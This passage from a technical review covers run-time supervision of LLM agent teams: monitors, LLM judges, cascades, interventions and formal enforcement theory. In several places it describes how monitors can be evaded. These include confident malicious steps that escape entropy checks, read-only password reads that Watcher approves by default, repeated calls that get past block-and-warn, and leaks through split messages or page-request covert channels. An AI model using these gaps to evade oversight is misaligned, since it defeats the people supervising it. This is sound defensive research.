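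Barbi and colleagues call the agents their monitor detects "rogue", but the word here means confused, since no agent in their games was trying to make the group lose. They read 50 alarms and found that an agent had shared false information in 48% of cases, kept asking about the same suspect in 16%, lost track of its role in 8% and forgotten an important fact in 4%. They found nothing wrong in the remaining 24%.

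An agent with bad aims and a clear plan need not be uncertain. If it has decided to delete a log file, it may give the command a probability close to 1. Its entropy will then be close to 0, and this monitor would rate the step as healthy. An honest agent can also be confidently wrong, and the retailer's researcher probably was, since the old help page gave it no reason for doubt. The gains in the detective game are therefore evidence about repairing mistakes and have little bearing on whether supervision keeps agents aligned.

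The method also needs the model's token probabilities. For GPT-4o, Barbi and colleagues could get them for only the ten most likely tokens at each position, and a provider may release none. A supervisor can instead ask the agent how likely it is to succeed, but the answers tend to be far too optimistic. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) found that some agents that succeeded 22% of the time predicted a success rate of 77%. Asking the agent to look for bugs in its work gave the best-calibrated estimates. Agents were often better at telling success from failure before they started than when they reviewed the finished work.

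A model's internal activations might reveal something that its confident output does not show. According to Cadena 3's *¿La solución para agentes de IA rebeldes?*, the company Goodfire is looking there for a signal that would be harder to fake than outward behaviour. The agent's model computes its activations anyway, so a small classifier that reads them adds little computation. But the supervisor needs access to the model's internals, which customers who rent the model online usually lack. Like *G-Safeguard*'s detector, the classifier may also miss kinds of misconduct it was not trained on.

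### Comparing the work with the task

Watcher also has "trailing monitors", language models that read a stretch of the session from time to time and compare what the agent is doing with what the user asked for. This can reveal a gradual drift that no single action would show. Apollo Research runs these monitors in the background, which allows a slower, more capable model. But the agent keeps working while they read, so the records might be gone by the time a trailing monitor noticed the retailer's script.

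The result also depends on which task the supervisor uses for the comparison. In *AgentMonitor* (Chan, Yu and colleagues, 2024), a language model gave each agent a personal score for following its own instructions and a collective score for its contribution to the group's result. An agent told to write nonsense could earn a high personal score and a low collective one.

Chan and colleagues combined these scores with features of the communication graph to predict how well teams would perform. The rank correlation between predicted and actual performance, which is 1 when both give the same order, was 0.89 when the task and team structure were in the training data and about 0.58 when either was absent. Their predictor can help a developer choose between teams, but it doesn't identify the step that a supervisor should stop.

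A language model can also judge single actions or whole sessions directly. It needs only text, and it can consider context in ways a fixed rule can't. Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) tested 16 models on 2,904 coding sessions with inserted failures. Each model rated the harm from 1 to 10. The models Apollo recommends as single judges cost $0.04 to $0.42 per session, and the fastest strong judge took about 20 seconds. That is fast enough for reviewing a finished session but slow for an agent that has to wait after every command.

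Judges gave the same conduct very different ratings. In one session, an agent that was supposed to fix a bug and write tests also ran a full production pipeline, which altered live data. Apollo's reference rating was 8, but Sonnet 4.6 gave the conduct 2, Opus 4.8 gave it 5 and GPT-5.5 gave it 7. Of these three, only GPT-5.5 would have triggered a supervisor that stops everything rated 6 or above. Some ratings were too high instead. GPT-5.4 Nano gave 8 to the exposure of a token that was public by design, where the reference was 2. A developer who replaces the judge therefore has to set the threshold again.

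The study also suggests that similar supervisors make the same mistakes. Errors had a correlation of up to 0.78 between pairs of Claude models and 0.76 between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Averaging scores from judges made by different companies worked better than asking one judge repeatedly. However, other language models produced the reference ratings, so a judge could score well by sharing their biases, though Apollo's researchers agreed with 99 of the 100 ratings they checked by hand.

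### Why most alarms are false

Even a good monitor raises mostly false alarms when harmful steps are rare. Suppose a group of agents takes 10,000 steps, of which 10 are harmful. A monitor that detects 95% of harmful steps and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones would raise about 9.5 true alarms and 9,990 × 0.02 ≈ 200 false ones, so fewer than 5% of its alarms would be real.

In general, if *h* is the share of steps that are harmful, *m* the miss rate and *f* the false alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

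*h*(1 − *m*) / [*h*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *h*)*f*].

Catching more harmful steps hardly helps in this example, because a monitor that caught all 10 would still raise 200 false alarms. For half the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.1%.

False alarms also accumulate over long runs. If they occur independently at 2% per step, a harmless run of 250 steps has a 1 − 0.98²⁵⁰ = 99.4% chance of raising at least one, and will raise five on average. In practice false alarms may cluster, because an agent that uses an unusual but legitimate command often uses it again. More runs would then finish without an alarm, but the average would still be five per run.

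How much false alarms matter depends on what an alarm does. Two hundred unnecessary hints may only waste some computation, but as many unnecessary restarts could stop the job from ever finishing. If every alarm goes to a person, that person may stop reading them carefully. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports this kind of fatigue among users who had to approve commands from Claude Code, the company's coding agent.

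### A cheap check before an expensive one

A common answer is a cascade, in which a cheap check examines every step and passes the suspicious ones to an expensive check. If the cheap check costs *c*₁ per step, the expensive one costs *c*₂, and the cheap check escalates a share *e* of steps, the average cost per step is

*C* = *c*₁ + *ec*₂.

If the second check takes 100 times as much compute as the first and runs on 6% of steps, the cascade uses 1 + 0.06 × 100 = 7 units per step, compared with 100 for running the second check on every step. When harmful steps are rare, almost every step the first check escalates is a false alarm. The escalated share *e* is then close to the first check's false alarm rate *f*₁, so the saving depends on that rate.

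As in the retailer's layered arrangement, a harmful step is stopped only if both checks flag it. If the cheap check misses a share *m*₁ of harmful steps and the expensive check wrongly clears a share *m*₂ of the rest, the overall miss rate is

*M* = *m*₁ + (1 − *m*₁)*m*₂,

so it can't be lower than *m*₁, however good the expensive check is. False alarms multiply instead: *F* = *f*₁*f*₂, where *f*₂ is the expensive check's false alarm rate on the harmless steps that it receives. It therefore makes sense to set the cheap check to escalate too much. Extra escalations cost money, but the second stage can correct them. Nothing later in the cascade can correct a miss.

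In the 10,000 steps above, a low-compute check might miss 2% of the harmful steps and flag 6% of the harmless ones. A high-compute check might then review the flagged steps, missing 3% of the harmful ones and wrongly flagging 2% of the harmless ones. The cascade still catches about 95% of harmful steps, but it raises only 12 false alarms instead of 200, so 44% of its alarms are real. This relies on the high-compute check being accurate on steps that already look suspicious, which are hard to judge. If it wrongly flagged 20% of the harmless steps it reviewed, there would be 120 false alarms.

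Claude Code's automatic two-stage check appears to show the same trade-off, according to figures from Anthropic's post summarised by the blog gu-log (2026). On 10,000 real tool calls, the first stage wrongly flagged 8.5%, and the two stages together only 0.4%. But on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions, the miss rate rose from 6.6% after the first stage to 17% after both. If those figures are right, the second stage cleared about 11% of the harmful actions the first had caught. With so few cases, the true miss rate after both stages could be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%.

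Apollo Research's *Apollo x Tailscale* (2026) introduced Watcher, a three-stage supervisor, in February. According to Apollo Research, fixed rules settle 55% of actions in its own traffic. A fast, cheap language model checks the rest and escalates roughly one in eight of them, or about 6% of all actions, to a more capable model, which makes the final decision. Watcher blocks fewer than 1 action in 1,000, so the last model must clear more than 98% of what reaches it. By default, the two models come from different companies, which should reduce the errors they share.

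Apollo reserves these blocking checks for harm that is immediate and hard to undo, such as leaked data or a deleted database. A security flaw in new code can wait for a slower review before release. Watcher also saves money by leaving tool results, which make up most of the text, out of its models' input. Apollo found that this reduced accuracy only slightly. Accuracy could fall further in the retailer's case, because the old help page was a tool result, and without it the supervisor couldn't tell that the researcher's source was out of date.

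In Apollo's tests, the default version caught 92.9% of the most harmful actions, those rated 8 to 10, and blocked no harmless ones. It added 3–5% to the cost of running the agent and 6–8% to the time. A "Lite" version caught 88.4% and added 1–3% to the cost, but 8–12% to the time.

These results come from Apollo, which developed Watcher. It inserted the harmful actions into real sessions and tuned Watcher on the same kind of test, so actions that Apollo did not anticipate may be harder to catch. Watcher raised no false alarms, but the test was too small to rule out occasional ones. Even if all 1,965 tool calls in the test set had been harmless, a false alarm rate of 0.15% could still have produced none. At that rate, 10,000 harmless steps would produce about 15 false alarms.

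The first stage may also let through some actions that Apollo considers dangerous. In its guidance for the language models, Apollo says that Watcher should stop an agent taken over by hidden instructions from reading a file of passwords, because a leak is likely to follow. But by default, Watcher approves read-only actions without showing them to a language model. Unless the customer adds a rule for that file, the agent can read the passwords, and the blocking stages can't intervene until it tries to send them somewhere.

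## What a supervisor can do to a running system

When a monitor detects a problem, the supervisor can do anything from sending a short note to removing an agent. *Wink* (2026) describes a similar range, from soft guidance to hard constraints. The table lists eight interventions roughly in order of force. Its last column covers the case where the supervisor acted too late and the retailer's executor has already deleted real customer records with no backup.

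| Intervention | What it needs | What it can still do after the deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Approve the step | A judgement that the step is sound | Nothing |
| Add a hint | A way to add text to what the agent reads, and an agent that follows it | Tell the agents to stop and report the loss |
| Rewrite what the agent sees | Control of messages and tool results, and correct information to put in them | Correct the researcher's report before it causes more deletions |
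| Verify a claim | Independent access to the facts | Find out which records are gone |
| Reset to an earlier point | Saved copies of the agents' context and of the files they changed | Restore the context, but not the records |
| Block a step | A position between the agent and its tools | Stop the next deletion |
| Isolate an agent | Control of its links to other agents | Stop it from misleading the others |
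| Remove an agent | Control of its access to tools, and someone to take over its work | Stop it from acting again |

The supervisor could have saved the records before the script ran by giving the coder a hint, correcting the report or blocking the script. Once the script has run, the supervisor can only limit further damage and find out how much has been done.

Hints use few tokens, typically 50 to 100 in *Your Agent Has a Genome* (2026). For example, if an agent takes 14 exploratory steps in a row without progress, the system sends it a message to stop and try a different strategy, though the agent may not comply. The system also had a rule that ended long runs, but its developers switched it off after finding that tasks lasting more than 15 steps succeeded 97.4% of the time. A needless hint would have done those runs little harm, whereas the rule would have ended nearly all of them unnecessarily.

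A developer who blocks a step must also decide what happens if the agent tries it again. *AgentLTL* (2026) offers four settings for each rule. The mildest logs a warning and runs the step. "Block and warn" stops the step, but if the agent immediately repeats the identical call, the system treats this as a deliberate override and runs it. A "soft block" stops the step every time and ends the run after a set number of blocked attempts. A "hard stop" ends the run at the first violation, though the paper's main experiments did not use it. Some formal enforcers can also insert a missing step or replace a bad one.

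A supervisor needs accurate information to block the right actions. In *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026), a small language model handles a simulated computer incident, and a monitor checks that any destructive repair has valid approval. The monitor gets the approval status from ordinary code, so it doesn't have to trust the language model's claim. It allowed the repair in a run with valid approval and blocked it when the approval was missing or out of date. These were single demonstration runs, so they show that the mechanism works but not how often it would fail.

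A reset needs the most preparation. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves the agent's context (everything its language model reads) together with the files in its workspace at every decision. If a supervisor restored only the files, the agent's context would no longer match them. After the reset, the agent also receives a summary of the failed attempt. With both models tested, this method solved more of 82 engineering tasks than continuing from the current state or restarting from the beginning with notes. However, the agent itself decided when to go back, so the result shows how useful a reset can be but doesn't measure how well a supervisor would time one.

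AgentRewind cannot undo network requests or calls to outside services. If an agent returns to a point before it sent an email, it may send the email again unless the summary mentions the first one.

Isolating an agent is different from removing it. The graph-based detectors isolate an agent by cutting its links to the others, which is enough if only its messages are dangerous. An isolated executor could still run a script it already had, so the retailer would also need to withdraw its access to the database.

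### SupervisorAgent

SupervisorAgent, which Lin and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, uses only the four mildest interventions. It reads each step after the tool has run and before the agent acts on the result, so it can correct misleading information from a web page but cannot stop a tool from deleting data.

The filter in Lin and colleagues' system has three triggers. The error trigger fires when a tool or program fails. The inefficiency trigger fires when an agent makes the same tool call several times in a row, and also at regular intervals even if nothing looks wrong. For GAIA, the main benchmark, they set these to five identical calls and every eighth step. The length trigger fires when a result is longer than 3,000 characters. The system also condenses the final report of any agent that has finished a subtask for another.

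Each trigger allows different actions:

- After an error, the supervisor has to intervene. It can rewrite the result, add a hint, or send a question to a separate verification agent that has its own tools.
- For inefficiency, it can add a hint or approve the step.
- For excessive length, it can only rewrite the result in a shorter form.

For errors and inefficiency, the supervisor reads the tasks and traces described earlier, but its prompt for shortening long results contains only the result. The model must therefore decide what to cut without information about what the agent is looking for, and Lin and colleagues tell it to keep anything that might be useful for any task.

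The supervisor can approve work that is clumsy but productive. The prompt instructs it to consider whether letting the agent finish would take fewer resources than interrupting it and having it start again another way. For example, the supervisor should let an agent on page 10 of a 13-page table continue, even if a search would have been faster. The supervisor can give at most two hints per subtask, which prevents an endless exchange with an agent that doesn't respond to them.

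One GAIA question shows a photograph of dogs in harnesses and asks which meat is mentioned in a story added to the harness manufacturer's website on 8 December 2022. Without supervision, one search agent scrolled down ten times, another scrolled seven times, and a third ran eight web searches before the system gave up. With supervision, an agent began paging through an 82-page blog, and the supervisor told it to search for the story by date instead. The supervisor later condensed a 47,902-character report to 1,438 characters, keeping the correct answer, bacon. The success can't be attributed entirely to supervision, because the unsupervised agents had searched the site of a different manufacturer, RC Pets rather than Ruffwear, where better search technique would not have helped them.

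GAIA's validation set has 165 questions at three levels of difficulty. With GPT-4.1 as the model, the system answered 84 correctly both with and without supervision, which is 50.91%. Level 1 stayed at 33 correct answers, Level 2 fell from 46 to 44, and Level 3 rose from 5 to 7. Average token use fell by 29.68%, from about 528,000 tokens per question to 371,000. This saving already includes the supervisor's own use, which averaged 15.45% of the supervised system's tokens. (The paper's appendix calls this a share of the unsupervised system's tokens, but the token counts don't fit that reading.)

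Supervision also made the system slower. The average time per question rose by 37%, from 234 to 321 seconds. Lin and colleagues then removed one part of the supervisor at a time, in an ablation study:

| Version | Correct answers out of 165 | Tokens saved | Average time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No supervisor | 84 | – | 234 |
| Full supervisor | 84 | 29.7% | 321 |
| Without error correction | 79 | 32.9% | 281 |
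| Without hints for inefficiency | 80 | about 31% | 272 |
| Without shortening | 82 | 16.0% | 236 |

Shortening long results clearly accounts for much of the saving. Lin and colleagues also conclude that error correction and hints protect accuracy, but they base this on differences of only five and four questions. The unsupervised system solved 12 more questions when given a second attempt at each, so differences this small could come from chance variation between runs. All three reduced versions also did worse than no supervisor at all, which is odd, because if each part helped, a supervisor with two of them should still have done better than none.

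Shortening can remove information that agents need. Lin and colleagues found that apparent clutter, such as a web page's HTML structure or a sign that the text had been cut off, helped agents decide what to do next. An agent that can't tell that a page continues may stop reading. They blame excessive shortening for small losses on some other benchmarks, such as a drop from 81.1 to 79.8 on DROP, a reading comprehension test. In OAgents, another multi-agent system, single results sometimes exceeded 200,000 characters, and the supervisor risked leaving out important details or inventing them when shortening the results.

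The savings also depend on the system. On the 30 GAIA questions that used the most tokens, supervision halved token use and raised the number of correct answers from 12 to 14. If Lin and colleagues chose those questions because their unsupervised runs had been unusually long, a second unsupervised run would probably have used fewer tokens too. With a system called AWorld, supervision raised correct answers on such a set of 30 from 7 to 11 but increased token use by 45% compared with AWorld alone. The paper reports a 36.5% saving because it compares SupervisorAgent with AWorld's guard agent, which uses even more tokens.

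Lin and colleagues describe the system as more robust partly because its token use varied less between questions. They did not test misconduct, or test resilience by making an agent faulty. Their results are good evidence that supervision can save tokens, though not time, but almost no evidence about whether it keeps agents aligned.

### AgentTether and LivePlan

SupervisorAgent's filter has no reference for what a good run would look like. *AgentTether* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) derives one from a failed first attempt, which the system only observes. After the failure, it links the steps that depend on one another, looks for unusual ones, and uses a language model to find the decision that went wrong. The agent then gets up to three more attempts, each starting with advice based on the latest diagnosis.

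Advice at the start of a run loses its effect. In 173 reruns with advice but no supervision, 99% of agents were still following it immediately afterwards, 71% after five tool calls and fewer than half after 13. (One violation counts against the rest of the run, so these figures can only fall.) AgentTether therefore watches the reruns for four signs of drift:

- The agent repeats the same tool call with the same inputs.
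- The meaning of its current action is too far from the task and the advice. AgentTether measures this as a distance between numerical representations of the two. The limit is 0.35 for destructive actions, 0.50 for most others and 0.55 for gathering information, so a deletion needs less of a deviation to attract attention. A language model checks the high-risk cases.
- The agent's actions don't match the corrections that the advice calls for, or it attempts an unexpected destructive step.
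- A required correction is still missing after at least five steps, or when the agent is about to finish.

Zhao and colleagues' AgentTether limits how much it interferes with the agent. It must base every intervention on one of these signs and on the current advice. It spaces interventions out, gives at most three reminders of missing corrections per run, and stops once the agent has made all the expected corrections. It usually adds a note to a tool result, but if the agent is about to end the run too early, it can insert a message that sends the agent back to work.

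The test used simulated customer service tasks in retail, air travel and banking, each handled by a single agent. The agent failed 123 of 261 tasks on the first attempt. Retrying up to three times solved 53 of those. Diagnostic advice solved 74 without run-time checks and 85 with them. The checks therefore account for 11 of the 32 tasks gained over plain retrying, and the advice for the other 21.

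Almost all of that benefit came from banking, where tasks are long. Supervision repaired 13 banking tasks that advice alone did not, and failed to repair three that advice alone did (*p* = 0.021). In air travel, each approach repaired two tasks that the other did not. When Zhao and colleagues repeated the banking test with GPT-5.4, supervision raised the number of repaired tasks only from 52 to 56 out of 86. They suggest that this model drifted less from the advice in the first place.

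AgentTether requires a signal that the first attempt failed and a task that can be restarted. A bank transfer can be rerun in a benchmark, but a real bank would have to reverse the first transfer before trying again.

LivePlan, the supervisor that checks coding agents for loops and skipped phases, works during the first attempt. It monitors the pattern of the agent's steps and has no information about the correct solution. It flags an agent as possibly stuck after seven consecutive steps in one phase. In unsupervised runs, the longest stretch in one phase averaged 5.6 steps when the agent solved the problem and 7.6 when it didn't. Because these averages are close, a limit of seven must also flag quite a few runs that are going well, but the agent receives only a hint.

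LivePlan blocks a step only when the agent skips a phase or is stuck in a loop, and never more than five times in a row. At least five steps must pass between calls to the language model that writes the advice. The model suggests only the next step, because a wrong plan for the whole task can mislead an agent for much longer. Ordinary code decides whether there is a problem before the model is called, which reduces the model's bias toward finding one.

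LivePlan's gains on the Python problems from SWE-bench Pro ranged from 5.5 percentage points with MiniMax-M2.5, the strongest of the three working models, to 15.2 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. On SWE-bench Verified, an older set of problems, they ranged from 5.0 to 11.2. Some of these gains may be luck, because running the agents twice without supervision gave different outcomes on 12% to 20% of the SWE-bench Pro problems. On the problems where both unsupervised runs agreed, the gains ranged from 3.4 to 9.9 points, about three fifths as large as on the full set. These figures may be too low, because they leave out the borderline problems, where advice is most likely to make a difference.

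### When correction does harm

A supervisor that rescues many failing runs can still be useless if it makes as many successful runs fail. Liu and colleagues compared LivePlan with three other ways of advising the same agents and counted how outcomes changed from the unsupervised runs. The table gives their combined results for the three models on SWE-bench Pro.

| Method | Failures that became successes | Successes that became failures |
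|---|---|---|
| LivePlan | 92 | 11 |
| Adviser every five steps | 99 | 44 |
| LivePlan's triggers with ready-made messages | 68 | 44 |
| New plan after a complete first run | 63 | 60 |

The adviser that intervened every five steps rescued slightly more runs than LivePlan, but LivePlan did better overall because it spoiled far fewer. Each row counts only the runs in which that method intervened. Some changes in both directions must be due to chance, and 11 lost successes is surprisingly few given how much outcomes vary between unsupervised runs. Liu and colleagues recommend repeated runs in future tests, which would show whether the number stays that low.

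Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, give a simple condition for when intervention helps. Let *p* be the share of runs that would fail without it, *r* the share of those that it rescues, and *d* the share of successful runs that it spoils. The success rate then changes by

*pr* − (1 − *p*)*d*,

which is positive only if *p* > *d*/(*r* + *d*). A supervisor that rescues 30% of failing runs and spoils 10% of good ones therefore helps only if more than 25% of runs would have failed. As agents improve, *p* falls, and a supervisor that used to help can start to do harm.

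Vasudev and colleagues used a small language model trained to predict failure to decide when to intervene in a running agent. Its AUROC was 0.94, meaning it gave a failing example a higher risk score than a successful one 94% of the time. When the model predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or let the action stand and added a warning. On 100 questions that required facts from several documents, intervening lowered the accuracy of the agent built on MiniMax-M2.1 from 64.0% to 38.5%, even in the best of four settings. In their best settings, one of two other models lost 2.3 points and the other lost nothing.

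They conclude that the agent's reaction to correction matters more than the accuracy of the predictions. The comparison doesn't fully separate the two, because the predictor was also least accurate for MiniMax-M2.1, with an AUROC of 0.90 compared with 0.98 and 0.97. But the damage was large for a modest difference in accuracy, and warnings, which look harmless, did at least as much harm as undoing actions.

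Intervention helped slightly where agents nearly always failed. In a pilot study of 50 tasks in a simulated household, the Qwen-3-8B agent had a failure rate of 89%. Intervention rescued about 12% of failing runs and spoiled about 56% of successful ones, so intervening would help only if the failure rate exceeded 82%. In the full test of 202 tasks, the best setting raised the success rate from 5.8% to 8.6%.

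Frequent intervention may contribute to failure. In AgentTether's banking test, the 13 tasks that supervision rescued averaged 11.3 interventions each, and the three that it spoiled averaged 29.3. Zhao and colleagues found that repeated warnings around a necessary action could make the agent keep revising its plan instead of carrying it out. With only three spoiled tasks, it is hard to rule out the reverse explanation, that runs already going badly triggered more warnings.

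Blocking actions can do similar damage. Zhuang and colleagues tried a version of their engineering test in which a separate model reviewed every action and rejected those it classified as unsafe. GPT-5.4, acting as the agent, solved markedly fewer tasks with this review than without it.

But success rates count all failures equally. The retailer might accept a few more unfinished scripts for a much lower chance of losing its customer records. In that case, it should weight *r* and *d* by the severity of the failures that supervision prevents and causes.

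### Correcting an agent or removing it

The limits that protect honest agents from too much correction also let persistent ones through. LivePlan stops blocking after five blocks in a row, so an agent that keeps trying to submit untested code will eventually succeed. AgentLTL's "block and warn" setting allows a blocked call as soon as the agent repeats it. That is reasonable when the agent may be right and the rule wrong, but not when the agent is trying to do something harmful.

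Suppose the retailer's coder repeatedly tries to delete awkward records, making 50 attempts in all. The supervisor misses 5% of attempts and stops the rest before they take effect. If it corrects the coder each time and lets it continue, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%, and on average 2.5 will succeed.

If the supervisor instead removes the coder at the first detection, harm occurs only if the supervisor misses the first attempt, because a removed coder can't try again. The chance that any attempt succeeds is therefore 5%.

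This comparison assumes that misses are independent. If the coder finds a kind of deletion that the supervisor never recognises, removal offers no protection, because the supervisor never triggers it. The comparison also assumes that nobody replaces the coder with another agent that behaves the same way. If the retailer starts a fresh copy of the same model after each removal, and the copies make the remaining attempts between them, the chance of at least one success returns to 92%. Finally, it assumes that the coder has not left behind instructions that other agents will carry out.

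Removal also costs the system some harmless agents. If the false alarm rate is 2% per step and false alarms are independent, an honest agent has a 1 − 0.98⁵⁰ = 64% chance of removal within 50 steps. Even if one agent in a thousand were harmful, the supervisor would remove well over 600 harmless agents for each harmful one. A soft block offers a middle course, because it tolerates a few alarms before it ends the run. If the supervisor removes an agent after *k* alarms, a persistent agent succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.95*ᵏ*:

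| Response to alarms | Chance that a persistent agent succeeds at least once | Chance that an honest agent is removed within 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Correct every time | 92% | 0% |
| Remove after three alarms | 14% | 8% |
| Remove after two alarms | 10% | 26% |
| Remove after one alarm | 5% | 64% |

Waiting for a third alarm nearly triples the risk from a persistent agent but cuts wrongful removals to about an eighth of their number. But if false alarms cluster, an honest agent will reach three alarms more often than the table shows.

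The right intervention depends on why the agent went wrong. Correcting the researcher's report is enough for a coder that was misled by it, but not for a coder with a bad habit. Both may send the same script at the first alarm, so the script alone may not reveal the cause. The supervisor could hold the script, correct the report and watch what the coder does next. If the coder tries again to delete the records, the faulty report is no longer a good explanation, and the supervisor can withdraw the coder's access to the database until a person has reviewed the case.

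## What watching step by step can enforce

A supervisor has to decide how to act on a running system from the steps taken so far, which limits the rules it can guarantee even if it never misreads a step. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider studied supervisors that follow a program step by step and halt it when the next step would break a rule, as firewalls and operating system file access controls do. He proved that such supervisors can enforce only safety properties, which are rules whose every violation becomes certain at a specific step of the trace.

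### Schneider's result

Let σ be a trace, which may be finite or endless, and let σ[..*i*] be its first *i* steps. A rule Γ is the set of traces that it allows. Γ is a safety property if

for every σ not in Γ, there is an *i* such that σ[..*i*]τ is not in Γ for any continuation τ.

A rule is a "safety" property, in the technical sense, if every trace that breaks it reaches a point after which nothing the agents do can make the trace acceptable. A ban on file names containing the letter "q" is a safety property, but a rule that every patient must eventually receive treatment is not.

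The proof uses three facts about a supervisor that can only halt the agents. First, the supervisor follows a single run, so the rule must accept or reject each trace without comparing it with others. Second, the supervisor has no information about the future. The agents might stop as soon as they complete a forbidden trace, leaving it as the final record, so the supervisor must halt them before they get there. This rules out every continuation of that trace, so a rule that rejects a finite trace must reject all its continuations too. Third, the supervisor must reach any rejection after a finite number of steps, because otherwise it would never halt the run.

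If a trace σ breaks the rule, the supervisor rejects it after some number of steps *i*, so it rejects σ[..*i*]. It must then also reject every continuation of σ[..*i*], so the rule is a safety property by definition.

Halting can't enforce every safety property. Suppose nobody may wait more than 60 seconds for a shared resource. A violation is certain once the 60 seconds have passed, but halting a program doesn't keep time from passing. If the limit is 60 steps instead, halting works, because a halted program takes no more steps.

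Many useful rules suit a lightweight supervisor because enforcing them takes very little memory. One of Schneider's examples forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file. The supervisor only has to record whether the program has read a file and, if it has, halt the program the next time it tries to send a message.

### Three rules for the retailer's agents

Suppose the retailer's executor holds a secret key to the database. "Never send the key outside the company" is a safety property, because no later step can undo a leak. A supervisor that inspects every outgoing message can halt the executor before the key leaves the company.

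The difficulty is recognising a "send". Schneider points out that a ban on sending works only if the supervisor's definition covers every way to send, and some of these may be buried deep in the system. The executor could split the key across two messages or include it in the address of a web page it requests. The proof does not cover routes missing from the definition.

Now suppose the agents discover that a customer with two records has paid twice, and the rule is "eventually return the funds". No finite trace breaks this rule, because the agents could always issue the refund at the next step. A supervisor that can only halt the agents therefore never has grounds to act, and halting them would prevent the refund anyway.

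Adding a deadline turns part of the rule into a safety property. If the agents may not take a 50th step before paying the refund, the supervisor can halt them after step 49, but the customer still has no money. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, explain that a rule of this kind has two parts. The limit on delay is a safety property, but the requirement that the agents pay is not, because a trace without the payment can still gain it later. Halting enforces only the limit, and only when the deadline is a step count rather than a date such as Friday.

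"Do what the user meant" fails for a different reason. The theory requires a test that accepts or rejects each trace, and nobody has an agreed test for intentions. In the retailer's case, the same trace could be right or wrong depending on a fact about the database that need not appear in the trace. If the records with an empty "region" field really were test entries, the coder's script would be a reasonable clean-up. Ligatti and colleagues warn that a supervisor may be unable to enforce a rule that depends on outside facts hidden from it.

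A language model can still judge whether a script fits the request, but its judgement is an estimate. The supervisor can then guarantee only that it stops whatever the model flags. The model's miss rate determines how much harm gets through.

Sometimes a narrower rule captures part of the intention. The retailer could require that every deleted record share an email address with a record that remains. A short program can check this against the database before each deletion, and it would have stopped the coder's script at the first customer without a second record. But the rule would let the coder delete the record of one of two family members who share an address. Someone also has to think of the rule beforehand, whereas a language model may detect a problem that nobody anticipated.

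### Holding back steps and adding new ones

A supervisor may be able to enforce more rules if it can do more than halt the program. Ligatti and colleagues compare four types of supervisor, which they model as automata (abstract machines that read one step at a time). A truncation automaton can only halt the program. A suppression automaton can also drop individual steps, while an insertion automaton can halt the program or add steps. An edit automaton can do all three.

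They judge each type by two requirements. Soundness means the steps that take effect always obey the rule. Transparency means if the agents already obey the rule, the supervisor doesn't change the effect of what they do. Without the transparency requirement, a supervisor could enforce almost any ban by blocking everything.

The extra powers add nothing if the supervisor must release each acceptable step before it receives the next, at least when the agents can take steps in any order. Suppose a trace breaks the rule now, but a later step could repair it. If the supervisor lets the trace through, the agents may stop there and leave the rule broken, but if it changes the trace, it has interfered with a run that might have ended well. The supervisor can therefore enforce only safety properties, which are rules whose violations no later step can repair.

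An edit automaton can enforce more rules if it can delay steps. Ligatti and colleagues describe a market where customers take apples and pay for them, in either order. The automaton holds back the first half of each purchase until the other half arrives, then releases both together. A customer who tries to take apples without paying never receives them. By holding back steps until the whole sequence is acceptable, an edit automaton can enforce any rule that a program can test, provided that every run eventually ends and that doing nothing is allowed.

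Some systems have no planned end. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker show in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005) that, for endless runs, an edit automaton can enforce rules with what they call the infinite renewal property. Under such a rule, an endless run is acceptable exactly when it keeps returning to a point where everything so far is acceptable. For example, if the rule is that any run that does something must eventually include an audit, the automaton holds everything back until the audit takes place.

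"Close every file you open" is not such a rule when there are several files. A program might always open the next file before closing the previous one. It closes every file eventually, but at least one is always open, so the automaton would never release the program's steps.

Delay is often impossible with agents built on language models, because they read the result of one step before choosing the next. If the supervisor holds back an email, the agent can't receive a reply. Ligatti and colleagues make the same point about email in general, noting that a supervisor can't send a message, see what the program does with the reply, and then take the message back. Basin (2012) refines Schneider's theory to deal with this by separating the actions a supervisor can prevent from those it can only observe.

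The retailer's database is an easier case. The supervisor can run the script in a transaction, a group of changes that the database either keeps or discards as a whole. The executor gets realistic results, and the changes become permanent only if they pass the checks. The supervisor could also enforce the refund rule by making the payment itself shortly before the deadline. The retailer would have to give it access to the payment system, which would be a rather dangerous power for a lightweight supervisor to hold.

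In the theory's terms, AgentLTL's "hard stop" setting for a rule is truncation, and its "soft block" setting is suppression that ends in truncation. Its "block and warn" setting lets a repeated call through, so it doesn't enforce the rule in Schneider's sense and can't guarantee that agents follow it.

### Rules about what could have happened

For some rules, even a perfect record of a single run is not enough to tell whether a system complies. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives a theory of such rules. An ordinary rule about traces is a set of allowed traces, while a hyperproperty is a set of allowed sets of traces, so whether a system satisfies it depends on all the runs the system could produce.

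For example, a supervisor can check from one trace whether the average response time in that run is below one second. If the limit applies to the average over all runs, one trace is not enough, because a slow run is acceptable when the others are fast enough.

Secret information flow is the more serious case. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that holds a secret bit *h* and outputs 0, 1 or the value of *h*, with nothing to determine which. Its possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is. A second system always outputs *h*. If *h* is 1, both systems can produce a trace in which the output is 1, but that trace is a leak only in the second. The systems differ in what they could have output if *h* had been 0, which the trace doesn't show.

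The retailer's coder could leak information in the same way. Suppose it requests one page of an outside help site if a certain customer is behind on payments and another page if not. Either request would look ordinary. To test for the leak, the retailer could rerun the coder on ten copies of the database, setting that customer's payment status by coin toss in each. An honest coder that picks each page half the time would match the suspected pattern in all ten reruns only about once in 1,024 tests. But ten reruns take ten times the computation of one, and the retailer has to know which secret to vary.

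*Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) surveys a decade of work on formal languages for such rules and methods for checking them, including monitoring. Finkbeiner places robustness in the same class because it concerns how a system's behaviour changes between runs. One successful supervised run therefore can't establish that a group of agents is robust.

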